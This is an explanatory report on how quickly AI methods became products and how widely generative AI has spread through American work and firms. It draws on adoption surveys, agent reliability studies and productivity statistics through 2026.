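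### Whether Google's caution delayed chatbots

Most people first knowingly used a transformer when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, almost five and a half years after the transformer paper. Google had invented the method but didn't launch its own chatbot, Bard, until March 2023 (Hespell, 2023, *Our 10 biggest AI moments so far*). Many people conclude that Google's caution held the technology back.

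Google was cautious about releasing its chatbots. In January 2020 it described one called Meena but declined to demonstrate it publicly, citing concerns about safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and kept that from the general public too. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then the head of AI at Google, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because its reputation was at risk.

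However, Google had published the transformer openly, and none of its rivals produced a popular chatbot before 2022 either. OpenAI had no search business to protect, yet it didn't release GPT-3 until June 2020. Scaling up seems to account for most of the three years between the transformer and GPT-3. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist then at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2 was close to useless at common-sense knowledge, while GPT-3 was about two-thirds good. Another researcher tried GPT-3 on problems from his recent students' dissertations and thought he could use it to reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, so releasing it in 2020 would probably not have had anything like the effect of ChatGPT.

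GPT-3 was still a poor chatbot. OpenAI had trained it to continue text, not to answer questions helpfully, and one early user found that it answered no when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. In January 2022, OpenAI made models trained on human feedback the default in its paid interface. In its tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3. Training on feedback therefore seems to explain much of the 29 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the usual delay between finishing a model and releasing it some of the rest. Meta's experience suggests the same. In August 2022 it opened BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, to the American public, but the chatbot never attracted an audience like ChatGPT's.

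The role of cost is harder to judge. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as the largest BERT, so running it for millions of people would have been very expensive in 2020. But OpenAI offered ChatGPT free from its launch in 2022, which suggests that by then a company willing to bear the expense could launch a chatbot.

If LaMDA was already as good as ChatGPT when Google announced it, caution accounts for about 18 of the 65 months between the transformer paper and ChatGPT. The real number is probably lower, since LaMDA would have needed more work before a public launch. Caution is therefore a better explanation for why Google released its chatbot after OpenAI than for why the public had to wait until 2022 for one.

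### Diffusion models for images

A diffusion model creates pictures by removing noise. During training, engineers add random noise to real pictures in many small steps, and the model learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A written description can steer the result.

In March 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea behind diffusion models, which they had borrowed from thermodynamics. Few researchers took it up, because generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to produce images that another will misclassify as real, made much better pictures. In June 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel showed that diffusion models could produce pictures of comparable quality. A year later, researchers at OpenAI reported that their diffusion models had outperformed adversarial networks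 on a standard test. But making one picture could require running a large network hundreds of times. In December 2021, Robin Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion, which reduced the computation needed by doing most of it on a compressed version of the picture.

OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to invited users in April 2022. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which uses latent diffusion. Anyone could download and run it on a home computer with a good graphics card. By late September, more than 1.5 million people were creating over 2 million images a day with DALL-E. Adobe, which sells software to professional designers, released a test version of its generator, Firefly, in March 2023 and opened it to general commercial use that September.

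Stable Diffusion appeared seven years and five months after the first paper on diffusion models, two years and two months after the 2020 result, and eight months after the paper on latent diffusion. Diffusion models were mostly neglected for the first five years, and no company tried to build a product with them.

### Human feedback, mixture-of-experts and long reasoning

Learning from human feedback is one of three other methods that are important in current language models. The first paper to apply it to deep networks came out in June 2017. Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, trained a model to predict their choices, and rewarded the robot for behavior that this model rated highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. OpenAI began applying the method to language in 2019, and by September 2020 it had a model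 whose summaries people preferred to ones written by humans. The method reached OpenAI's paid interface in January 2022, four years and seven months after the first paper. Language models first had to become good enough to be worth training in this way.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each input to only a few of them, so engineers can enlarge the model without a matching rise in the computation for each answer. Robert Jacobs and colleagues published the idea in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made it work in very large language networks in January 2017. Microsoft started using such models in its translation service in March 2022, 31 years after the first paper and five after the second. The method helps most when a model is so large that running all of it is expensive, and few companies had a model of that size to sell before about 2020.

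Long reasoning before answering is the most recent of the three. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more math problems when the prompt included worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try this immediately. But OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length without such prompting, until September 2024, 32 months later.

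### How uptake differs between uses of AI in music

The same method can also reach some uses years before others. In *Where Does AI Innovation Go?*, Liang, Ning and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,839 papers on AI and music by purpose and method. They counted the years between a method family's first appearance anywhere in AI music research and its first appearance in work on a particular purpose. They did this for three recent families, which were transformers, diffusion models and foundation models (large general-purpose systems).

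| Purpose | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|
| Generating music | 0.33 |
| Searching and analyzing music | 2.33 |
| Copyright, safety and governance | 3.33 |
| Education | 4.33 |
| Health | 5.00 |

The data are in whole years, so 0.33 means music generation researchers took up two of the families with no recorded lag and the third a year later. Liang and colleagues suggest that lags differ because generation has large datasets and standard tests, while education and health require evidence that a method works in a real setting. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

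Their lags also describe research papers, which may never lead to products. Field size could explain part of the pattern, since the collection contains 1,522 papers on generation and only 114 on health. A small field is more likely to go several years without a paper on any given method, even if its researchers are equally interested in it. The average for health is probably too low because it leaves out diffusion models, which no health paper in the collection had used.

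Measuring lags automatically across all of AI is harder. *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (Bin Ramli, 2026) compared the text of 20,000 preprints with 10,000 American patent records and found that patents on each topic peaked 2.5 to 8 years before the papers. Companies are very unlikely to have been patenting AI methods eight years before researchers wrote about them. The sample itself probably pushes the peak in papers later, because the preprints run into 2026, when their number jumps, while the patents stop in 2025.

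### What the histories have in common

For now, dates traced by hand are a better guide. The table gives them for nine methods, with lags measured to the first product.

| Method | First paper | Decisive result | First product | Mass use | Years from first paper | Years from decisive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for speech | 1989 | May 2011 | June 2012 | 2012 | 23 | 1.1 |
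| Mixture-of-experts | 1991 | Jan. 2017 | March 2022 | By 2025 | 31 | 5.2 |
| LSTM for speech | 1997 | Feb. 2014 | By Aug. 2015 | 2015 | At most 18 | At most 1.5 |
| CTC for speech | 2006 | May 2013 | Sept. 2015 | 2015 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Neural translation | Sept. 2014 | Sept. 2014 | May 2015 | 2015–16 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Diffusion models | March 2015 | June 2020 | Aug. 2022 | 2022 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Transformers | June 2017 | Oct. 2018 | April 2019 | 2019 (search), 2022 (chatbots) | 1.8 | 0.5 |
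| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | Sept. 2020 | Jan. 2022 | 2022 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Long reasoning | Jan. 2022 | Jan. 2022 | Sept. 2024 | 2025 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The length of the lag depends heavily on the start date. The median is 7.4 years from the first paper but about a year and a half from the decisive result. Deep networks for speech have the second-longest lag by the first measure and the third-shortest by the second. To forecast when a new method will reach the market, it therefore helps to know whether it already beats the alternatives on a realistic task. If it does, one to three years is a reasonable guess. If it doesn't, these histories are little help, because the wait for a decisive result ranged from zero to more than twenty years.

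Even the shorter lags depend on which result we call decisive, and it's easy to favor one that came just before a launch. Moving the decisive result for diffusion models to December 2021 would cut their lag from 2.2 years to 0.7. The table also includes only methods that succeeded. Capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues presented in 2017 as a better way for computers to recognize objects, got much attention but have yet to lead to a widely used product.

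Having an existing product seems to shorten the lag more than anything else. Neural translation and transformers have the shortest lags after a decisive result, and in both cases a company improved a service it already ran for many millions of people. Users didn't have to buy, learn or decide anything. Image generators and reasoning models had to become products in their own right, and they took more than two years. Mixture-of-experts is an exception, since Microsoft added it to an existing service and the lag was still five years. Speed and running costs delayed speech, translation and search, but in the documented cases engineers overcame them in months. Mistakes such as a mistranslated menu also rarely hurt anyone, and none of these products faced the safety requirements that self-driving cars and medical imaging have to meet.

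The four methods from before 2010 took between 9 and 31 years to get from first paper to product, and the five later ones took less than 8. This comparison is biased toward short recent lags, because the table leaves out recent methods that still have no product, and no lag for a method from 2017 could yet exceed nine and a half years. Lags from the decisive result to product are less affected, and they show no decline. They average at most 1.4 years for the four results from before 2015 and 2.4 for the five since, or 1.7 without mixture-of-experts. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish that lags are getting longer, but they don't support the common belief that AI companies now turn a proven method into a product faster than they did in 2012.

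## How widely and how deeply generative AI is used

By mid-2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, most American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), and nearly half of American workers used it for their jobs. But workers used it during only about 6% of the country's working hours. Estimates of the share of firms that have adopted it range from 25% to 90%, mostly because researchers ask different people different questions.

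### Use by individuals

In May 2026, 62% of American adults used generative AI at work or in their personal lives, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a web page that tracks several surveys. Nearly 90% of these users used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day, or roughly 15% of adults. The surveys rely on self-reports, and respondents may not count AI built into other software, such as autocomplete.

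The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 44% used ChatGPT, up from 18% in 2023, and 24% used Google's Gemini. Nearly half used a chatbot of any kind. That is well below 62%, perhaps because some people use generative AI only in other forms.

Small differences in a survey question can substantially change estimates of AI use. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, based on a Census Bureau survey from June 2025. But respondents answered for everyone in their household over the previous two months, so the share of individuals who had used AI was presumably lower.

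*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, measures the share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in a nationally representative online survey. The share dipped from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0% in the next quarter, then rose every quarter to reach 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

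Other surveys disagree about whether use at work is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Gallup has also found a rise, while the economist Jonathan Hartley and his colleagues have found a fall. The rise seems more likely to be real, since one lower reading may be noise. Bick and colleagues' series also fell once, in late 2024, and then gained 14 points in eighteen months.

Many of these workers use AI only now and then. In the same survey, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs as of November 2025, 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had done so daily (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Federal Reserve note).

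Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". According to a St. Louis Fed summary of their results, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Adoption looks shallower still by task, since less than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. So even among people who do nearly the same work, some use AI and others don't.

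### Why estimates for firms disagree

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and around 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026. Large firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Willison (2026) averaged the latest six rounds and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

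Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found much higher use. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks ran three of the four surveys, which helped recruit real executives. Executives ticked the technologies their business was using from a list that included text generation with language models, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, and robotics. On average 69% of firms used at least one, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. Only 41% used language models to generate text.

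*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains what two other often-cited figures count. One comes from Ramp, which handles business spending and looks for payments to AI suppliers among its customers. The other comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries about their organizations.

| Source | What counts as use | How firms are counted | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
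| Kent Applied, from Census data | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Each US firm equally | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | 24.6% |
| Benaich, from Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | Ramp's US customers | Sept. 2026 | 55.9% |
| Allen, from the Atlanta Fed | Current use of language models | US firms, by number of employees | Nov. 2025 | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, from the Atlanta Fed | Current use of any listed AI technology | US firms, by number of employees | Nov. 2025 | 78% |
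| Benaich, from McKinsey | Regular use in at least one business function | Respondents worldwide, by their country's GDP | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The estimates differ partly because they weight firms differently. The Census Bureau's main figure counts every firm equally. The Atlanta Fed gives large firms far more weight, so its result approximates the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI. Weighting matters because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers.

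Allen thinks the estimates vary probably mainly because of differences in samples and in the unit counted. Weighting alone doesn't seem to explain the 60-point gap between 18% in the Census survey and 78% in the Atlanta Fed's. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, gets 18% when it counts firms equally and 32% when it weights the same Census answers by employment. That accounts for 14 of the 60 points. The other 46 must come mainly from differences in the questions, who answers them, and which firms choose to take part.

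Wording has a large effect. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". An accountant who used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably say no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". EIG, an American research group, reports that 10% of businesses said yes to the old question in September 2025 and 17.3% said yes to the new one two months later. The Atlanta Fed's list may raise the figure further by reminding executives of older uses, such as machine learning in a fraud filter, and it has no two-week limit. Since October 19, 2026, after a presidential order, the Census Bureau has instead asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI, so results from before and after that date may not be directly comparable.

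Survey results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. A chief executive is more likely to know, but may also feel pressure to appear up to date. Some employees use AI without telling their managers, which would lower reported use in surveys of firms but not in surveys of workers. Allen doubts that this hidden use still explains much of the difference, given how many executives report AI use.

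Ramp's figure doesn't rely on people's memories, but it misses free tools, and Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarizes the Ramp data as showing that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI, which overstates the result because the data cover only Ramp's customers. McKinsey's sample leans toward big companies, since 36% of respondents work at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census survey is the best guide to how many American businesses use AI, and the Atlanta Fed's is better for estimating how many workers are employed by businesses that use it.

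### Whether firms expect to use less of it

Executives answered similar questions between May and July 2026, this time in seven countries. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that firms in most of them expected to use less generative AI over the next three years, with the largest falls in the United States, Britain and Germany. They expected to use more of every other kind of AI the survey listed. A net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some.

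Taken literally, this would mean that firms' use of generative AI is near its peak. Some firms may have tried a chatbot and found little use for it. But in the earlier round, Yotzov and colleagues asked which technologies a business was using and then which it intended "to make use of over the next three years". An executive whose staff already used a language model might have thought the second question covered only new technologies and left language models unticked.

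The British results from that round suggest that many did. In information and communications, 83% of firms used some form of AI but only 79% intended to. In finance and insurance, the figures were 86% and 80%. It is hard to believe that one in fourteen finance firms using AI planned to give up all of it, including machine learning. If the 2026 questions kept this wording, the expected fall in generative AI use is weak evidence that use will fall.

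Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms in the Census survey expected to be using AI within six months, and actual use was in line with that by the end of June. A year later, 22% expected to be using it within the same span. The actual share was 19.8% in early May and had passed 24% by October.

### Hours of use

Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, measuring each from the release of its first mass-market product. About 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI within two years. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the PC after three. At work, generative AI had spread about as fast as the PC.

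In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this comparison leaves out how heavily people use the technology. Of the 40% who used generative AI in August 2024, most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The comparison also doesn't account for price, since a PC was expensive and anyone can try a chatbot for free. They thought it "quite possible" that generative AI had, by some measures, spread much more slowly than the PC.

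The share of all work hours that involve AI is the share of workers who use it multiplied by the share of their hours in which they use it, provided users work about as long as everyone else. If 50% of workers use AI for 5% of their hours, a headline could report that half of workers use AI even though it is involved in only 2.5% of all work hours.

Newer estimates are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses Bick and colleagues' survey, reports that generative AI assisted 4.1% of work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures aren't quite comparable with the range Narayanan and Kapoor used. Even the 4.1% is above the top of their range, though the share of workers using AI dipped in the months between the two estimates. The difference therefore probably comes from how Bick and colleagues estimated hours.

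An independent survey gives a similar result. In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 American workers how long they had spent actively using generative AI for their jobs in the previous week. Including people who hadn't used it, the average was 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Executives averaged 1.5 hours, and 28% of them didn't use AI at work.

With 45.2% of workers using AI and 6.3% of all work hours involving it, the average user used it for about 14% of their working time, or between five and six hours in a 40-hour week. The figure was about 13% in late 2024, so average use per user hardly changed, and nearly all the growth in hours came from new users. Established users may still have come to use AI more, if newcomers who use it less have held the average down.

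Narayanan and Kapoor's main point therefore holds. The share of workers who use AI is still about seven times the share of work hours that involve it, and if every worker used AI as much as current users do, it would assist only 14% of hours. Their suggestion that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC remains open. A clerk with a PC in 1984 may well have used it for half the day, but testing the idea would require figures for hours of PC use, which they did not provide.

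*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay written in response, objects that surveys of adults leave out AI that businesses build into their own systems and probably miss the heaviest users. The first objection has some force, because if a company's software sorts incoming mail with a language model, no worker will report that as time spent using AI. The essay offers no evidence for the second. It also argues that search engines, social media and smartphones are better comparisons than the PC, because each spread within years. That seems fair as a comparison of how quickly people get access, but people could take up social media without their employers reorganizing anything.

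Hours of use may also become a worse measure as the tools improve. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, and leaves it working all afternoon might report ten minutes of use. Averages also don't show how concentrated use is. Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify the investment in AI, even if most workers barely use it.

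### What the figures imply about full diffusion

Early adoption of generative AI was fast. If use at work keeps growing at roughly its recent pace, half of American workers will be using it about four years after ChatGPT's launch. It is much harder to estimate when nearly all of them will, because very different growth curves fit the data so far.

If use at work follows a logistic curve and every worker eventually adopts, fitting the curve to the 31.0% of late 2024 and the 45.2% of spring 2026 puts 90% adoption in 2032. Starting the fit one quarter earlier, at 33.3%, moves that date to 2034. If only 60% of workers ever adopt, the curve fitted to the first pair of figures reaches nine tenths of that ceiling by late 2027 and then flattens. Quarterly gains shrank from 3.4 points in late 2025 to 1.8 in spring 2026, which might be the first sign of a low ceiling or just chance.

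The uncertainty is greater for hours. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, the share of hours assisted by AI rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or about a third each year. It will reach half of all hours in around 30 years if it keeps adding the same number of points, or in about seven if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Even the recent trend is uncertain. TechInformed reports a St. Louis Fed estimate of 5.2% for January and February 2026, so either half of the growth since late 2024 came within a few months or the estimates aren't precise enough to show the pace.

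## Integration into firms and work

A firm can give its whole staff access to an AI model within days, but it may need years to reorganize its work enough to profit from the model. In the meantime, employees can save time without the firm producing more. Measured productivity may fall during the reorganization, so disappointing early results are hard to interpret.

### What a firm has to change

The model first needs access to the firm's data. An assistant that answers customers' complaints needs their orders, their contracts and the refund policy, which may be in three systems with conflicting records. Costa (2026) writes in *The Deployment Wall* that assembling clean, searchable data often takes more effort than any other part of the job. The assistant also has to respect existing permissions, so that an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file can't get its contents by asking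 a chatbot.

Next, the firm has to redesign tasks. Suppose a new software feature takes ten weeks, and engineers spend two of them writing code. AI that makes coding four times as fast saves a week and a half, but the other eight weeks of meetings, design and approval are unchanged. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), an Axios report on how executives are getting on with AI, a workplace consultant similarly complained that AI had sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

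Checking output can use up much of the time that AI saves. If a model drafts in five minutes a report that used to take an hour, but an employee needs 35 minutes to check it, the saving is 20 minutes rather than 55. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) describes an extreme case at the company that makes the Claude models. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they began building tools to monitor the agents instead.

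Training and encouragement also affect how much people use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. Where employers offered no encouragement, chatbots or training, about 40% of workers had tried a chatbot for work and 7% used one daily. Where they offered all three, 93% had tried one, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. This support may not have caused all of the difference, since employers are more likely to provide it where chatbots are already useful.

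Finally, the firm has to change who makes decisions. An agent that can prepare a refund in seconds saves little time if every refund waits two days for a manager. The firm must decide which refunds the agent can issue alone and who is responsible for its mistakes. Managers may resist, and Peck reports that Anthropic's filing to go public lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. A consultant told Peck that people who fear being held liable are stopping projects. Banks, for example, worry about having to pay when a customer's agent buys something the customer didn't want.

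A project must get through all of these steps and can fail at any of them. Costa models a deployment as six stages, from choosing a model to realizing a profit. If 61% of projects survive each stage, only about 5% survive all six. That matches a widely repeated finding by MIT's Project NANDA that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit or loss. But Costa's survival rates are illustrative, and many other sets of rates would produce the same result, so the match isn't evidence for his model. He also works for HCLTech, an IT services company, and draws partly on his own experience deploying AI for clients.

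### Why average accuracy is not enough

A model that is usually right may still be unable to do a long task alone. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36%. To finish 95% of ten-step tasks, the model would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

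The calculation is too pessimistic when errors cluster. An agent that fails every step of one task in twenty and no steps of the rest gets 95% of steps right and also completes 95% of tasks. Agents can also sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes. If checking corrects four out of five errors, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and the agent completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time. The firm then has to work out what the checking costs and whether it can tell which tasks still went wrong. If it could predict which tasks would fail, it could give those to people and leave the rest to the agent.

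Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure such qualities separately from accuracy. They borrowed four from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated attempts, and robustness means coping with changed conditions. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety means that its failures do limited harm. They split these into twelve metrics. The one for consistent outcomes is:

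C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while one that succeeds on half its attempts at every task scores 0, although both are 50% accurate. An agent that succeeds on four out of five attempts at every task scores only 0.36.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required browsing the web and handling files, and another set of 26 involved serving an airline's customers, for instance by changing bookings and issuing refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

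Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the web and file tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when someone merely rephrased the request. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on the web and file tasks they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A firm would need models to do this if it wanted to check only the doubtful answers. Recent models broke fewer of the airline's rules, but the most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

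Firms may have gained more from newer models than these scores suggest. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio, so a model whose success rate falls from 40% to 38% when tools fail scores the same as one whose rate falls from 80% to 76%. The second model completes twice as many tasks. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that the reliability a firm needs depends on whether a person reviews the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the others may be useful for assisting a worker but unacceptable for replacing one. They think this helps explain why coding assistants spread widely despite their errors, since a programmer normally reviews the code before anyone uses it. A customer-service agent, by contrast, can send a refund before anyone reviews the decision.

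### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how all this work can make measured productivity fall before it rises. The theory concerns general purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which are widely usable, keep improving and lead to further inventions. To benefit from one, a firm has to invest in equipment and also in new procedures, training and software. These last three are valuable intangible investments, but national accounts mostly fail to count them.

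Economists usually estimate productivity growth as whatever part of output growth they can't attribute to extra capital or labor:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

At first, a firm uses workers and equipment to build intangible assets. The statistics include these inputs but not the assets, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the assets help the firm produce more goods. The statistics include the extra goods but still omit the assets, so measured growth is too high. The error eventually disappears if the economy's rate of intangible investment becomes steady.

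Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganize the firm around AI, building $1 million worth of procedures and skills each year. They then return to their old jobs, and output rises to 15% above its original level.

| Period | Workers making goods | Measured output per year | Uncounted assets built per year | Measured output per worker |
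|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10 million | None | $100,000 |
| Reorganization | 90 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
| After | 100 | $11.5 million | None | $115,000 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%. If the new assets are counted as output, total output never falls, and it rises by 15% at the end. Even the 15% overstates the gain in efficiency. If a normal return on $2 million of assets is $300,000 a year, that much of the firm's extra $1.5 million comes from having more capital.

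Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the stock market to estimate assets that nobody records. If a firm's market value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they treat much of the difference as intangible capital. With this adjustment, they find that American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mostly because of software. They thought the effects of AI were still small at the time, but growing. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly, so it would overstate intangible capital during a stock market bubble.

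The theory's main weakness is that a lag and a failure look alike at first. If the reorganization in the example had been a waste of money, the firm's measured output would have been just as low for those two years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that slow productivity growth might mean the technology's promise is unfounded. Their theory also doesn't specify how long the dip should last. They cite a half-century of stagnant wages during Britain's industrial revolution and the generation that factories needed to adapt to electricity. Someone who believes in AI can therefore answer any disappointing figure by asking for more time. A fairer test is whether firms that reorganize early outperform similar firms that don't.

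### Evidence from workers and firms

Humlum and Vestergaard's study comes closest to such a test. Its 25,000 respondents worked at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, accounting, teaching and customer support. The researchers linked the survey answers to official monthly records of pay and hours through December 2024. They then compared pay and hours for chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch, and made a similar comparison between workplaces.

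Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on pay or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result held for daily users and for workplaces that had invested in chatbots and training. But about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with about 8% elsewhere. They see this as a sign that firms are in the trough of a J-curve.

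That is possible, but the data don't establish it. People would also write rules and review output for a technology that was never going to raise productivity. However, the lack of an effect on pay is weak evidence against higher productivity. The researchers could not measure output because the company accounts available to them ended in 2022. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3%. If employers turned all of that into output and passed a third of the gain on to workers as wages, pay would rise by 1%, which is too small for the study to rule out.

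The evidence from 2026 is less rigorous. Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives found widespread use of AI but, as Humlum and Vestergaard summarize it, little perceived effect on employment or revenue per worker. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. This supports the idea that reorganization is valuable, but the companies were all Anthropic customers, and Faisal notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy.

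The executives and consultants in Peck's November 2026 report were mostly still waiting for results. One participant at a dinner for human resources executives had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows, though several of Peck's sources sell advice on reorganizing companies. Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, whose data show that revenue per worker and profit margins are flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Slok concludes that AI has had "zero financial payoff" for companies outside technology. That conclusion is too strong, because revenue per worker also depends on prices and demand, and some firms could have gained while others lost. Peck makes an exception for software engineering, where she sees little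 doubt that AI has changed the work.

### Output per hour across the economy

American output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average for the current business cycle, which the Bureau put at 2.2% a year in early 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure from the same agency, but it is growth within a single quarter, converted to an annual rate. The equivalent figure for manufacturing was only 0.3%.

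Both main figures will probably rise. They date from early November, and the government later raised its estimate of the quarter's economic growth by 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate (Chinn 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*). If hours worked stay the same, the revision would add 0.2 or 0.3 points to the 2.1%.

Productivity growth looks better over a longer period. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco showing that business-sector output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% during the technology boom of 1996 to 2004. More investment and heavier use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points of the recent 2.5, nearly double their earlier contribution. That leaves about 1.2 points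 for everything else, up from roughly 0.8. Better use of AI could explain some of that 0.4-point increase, but so could many other things. Some of the investment also went into AI, so this breakdown doesn't isolate AI's effect.

The expected effect is small anyway. Suppose the 45% of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs each save 3% of their time, as in Denmark, and use that time to produce more. Output would be about 1.4% higher, or around 0.4 points a year over the three and a half years from early 2023 to mid-2026. An effect of that size could easily go undetected in national figures. Equally, the recent acceleration is not good evidence that firms have learned to use AI well.

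### Whether the models were the real limit

Firms may have gained little simply because the models weren't good enough until recently. Danish workers in 2024 were mostly using chatbots that could draft an email but could not be trusted with a long task. If so, the missing gains are weak evidence of how slowly firms reorganize, and better models could bring gains quickly. Rabanser and colleagues' results give this view some support, since a firm would be right to delay automating a process if the available agents failed unpredictably.

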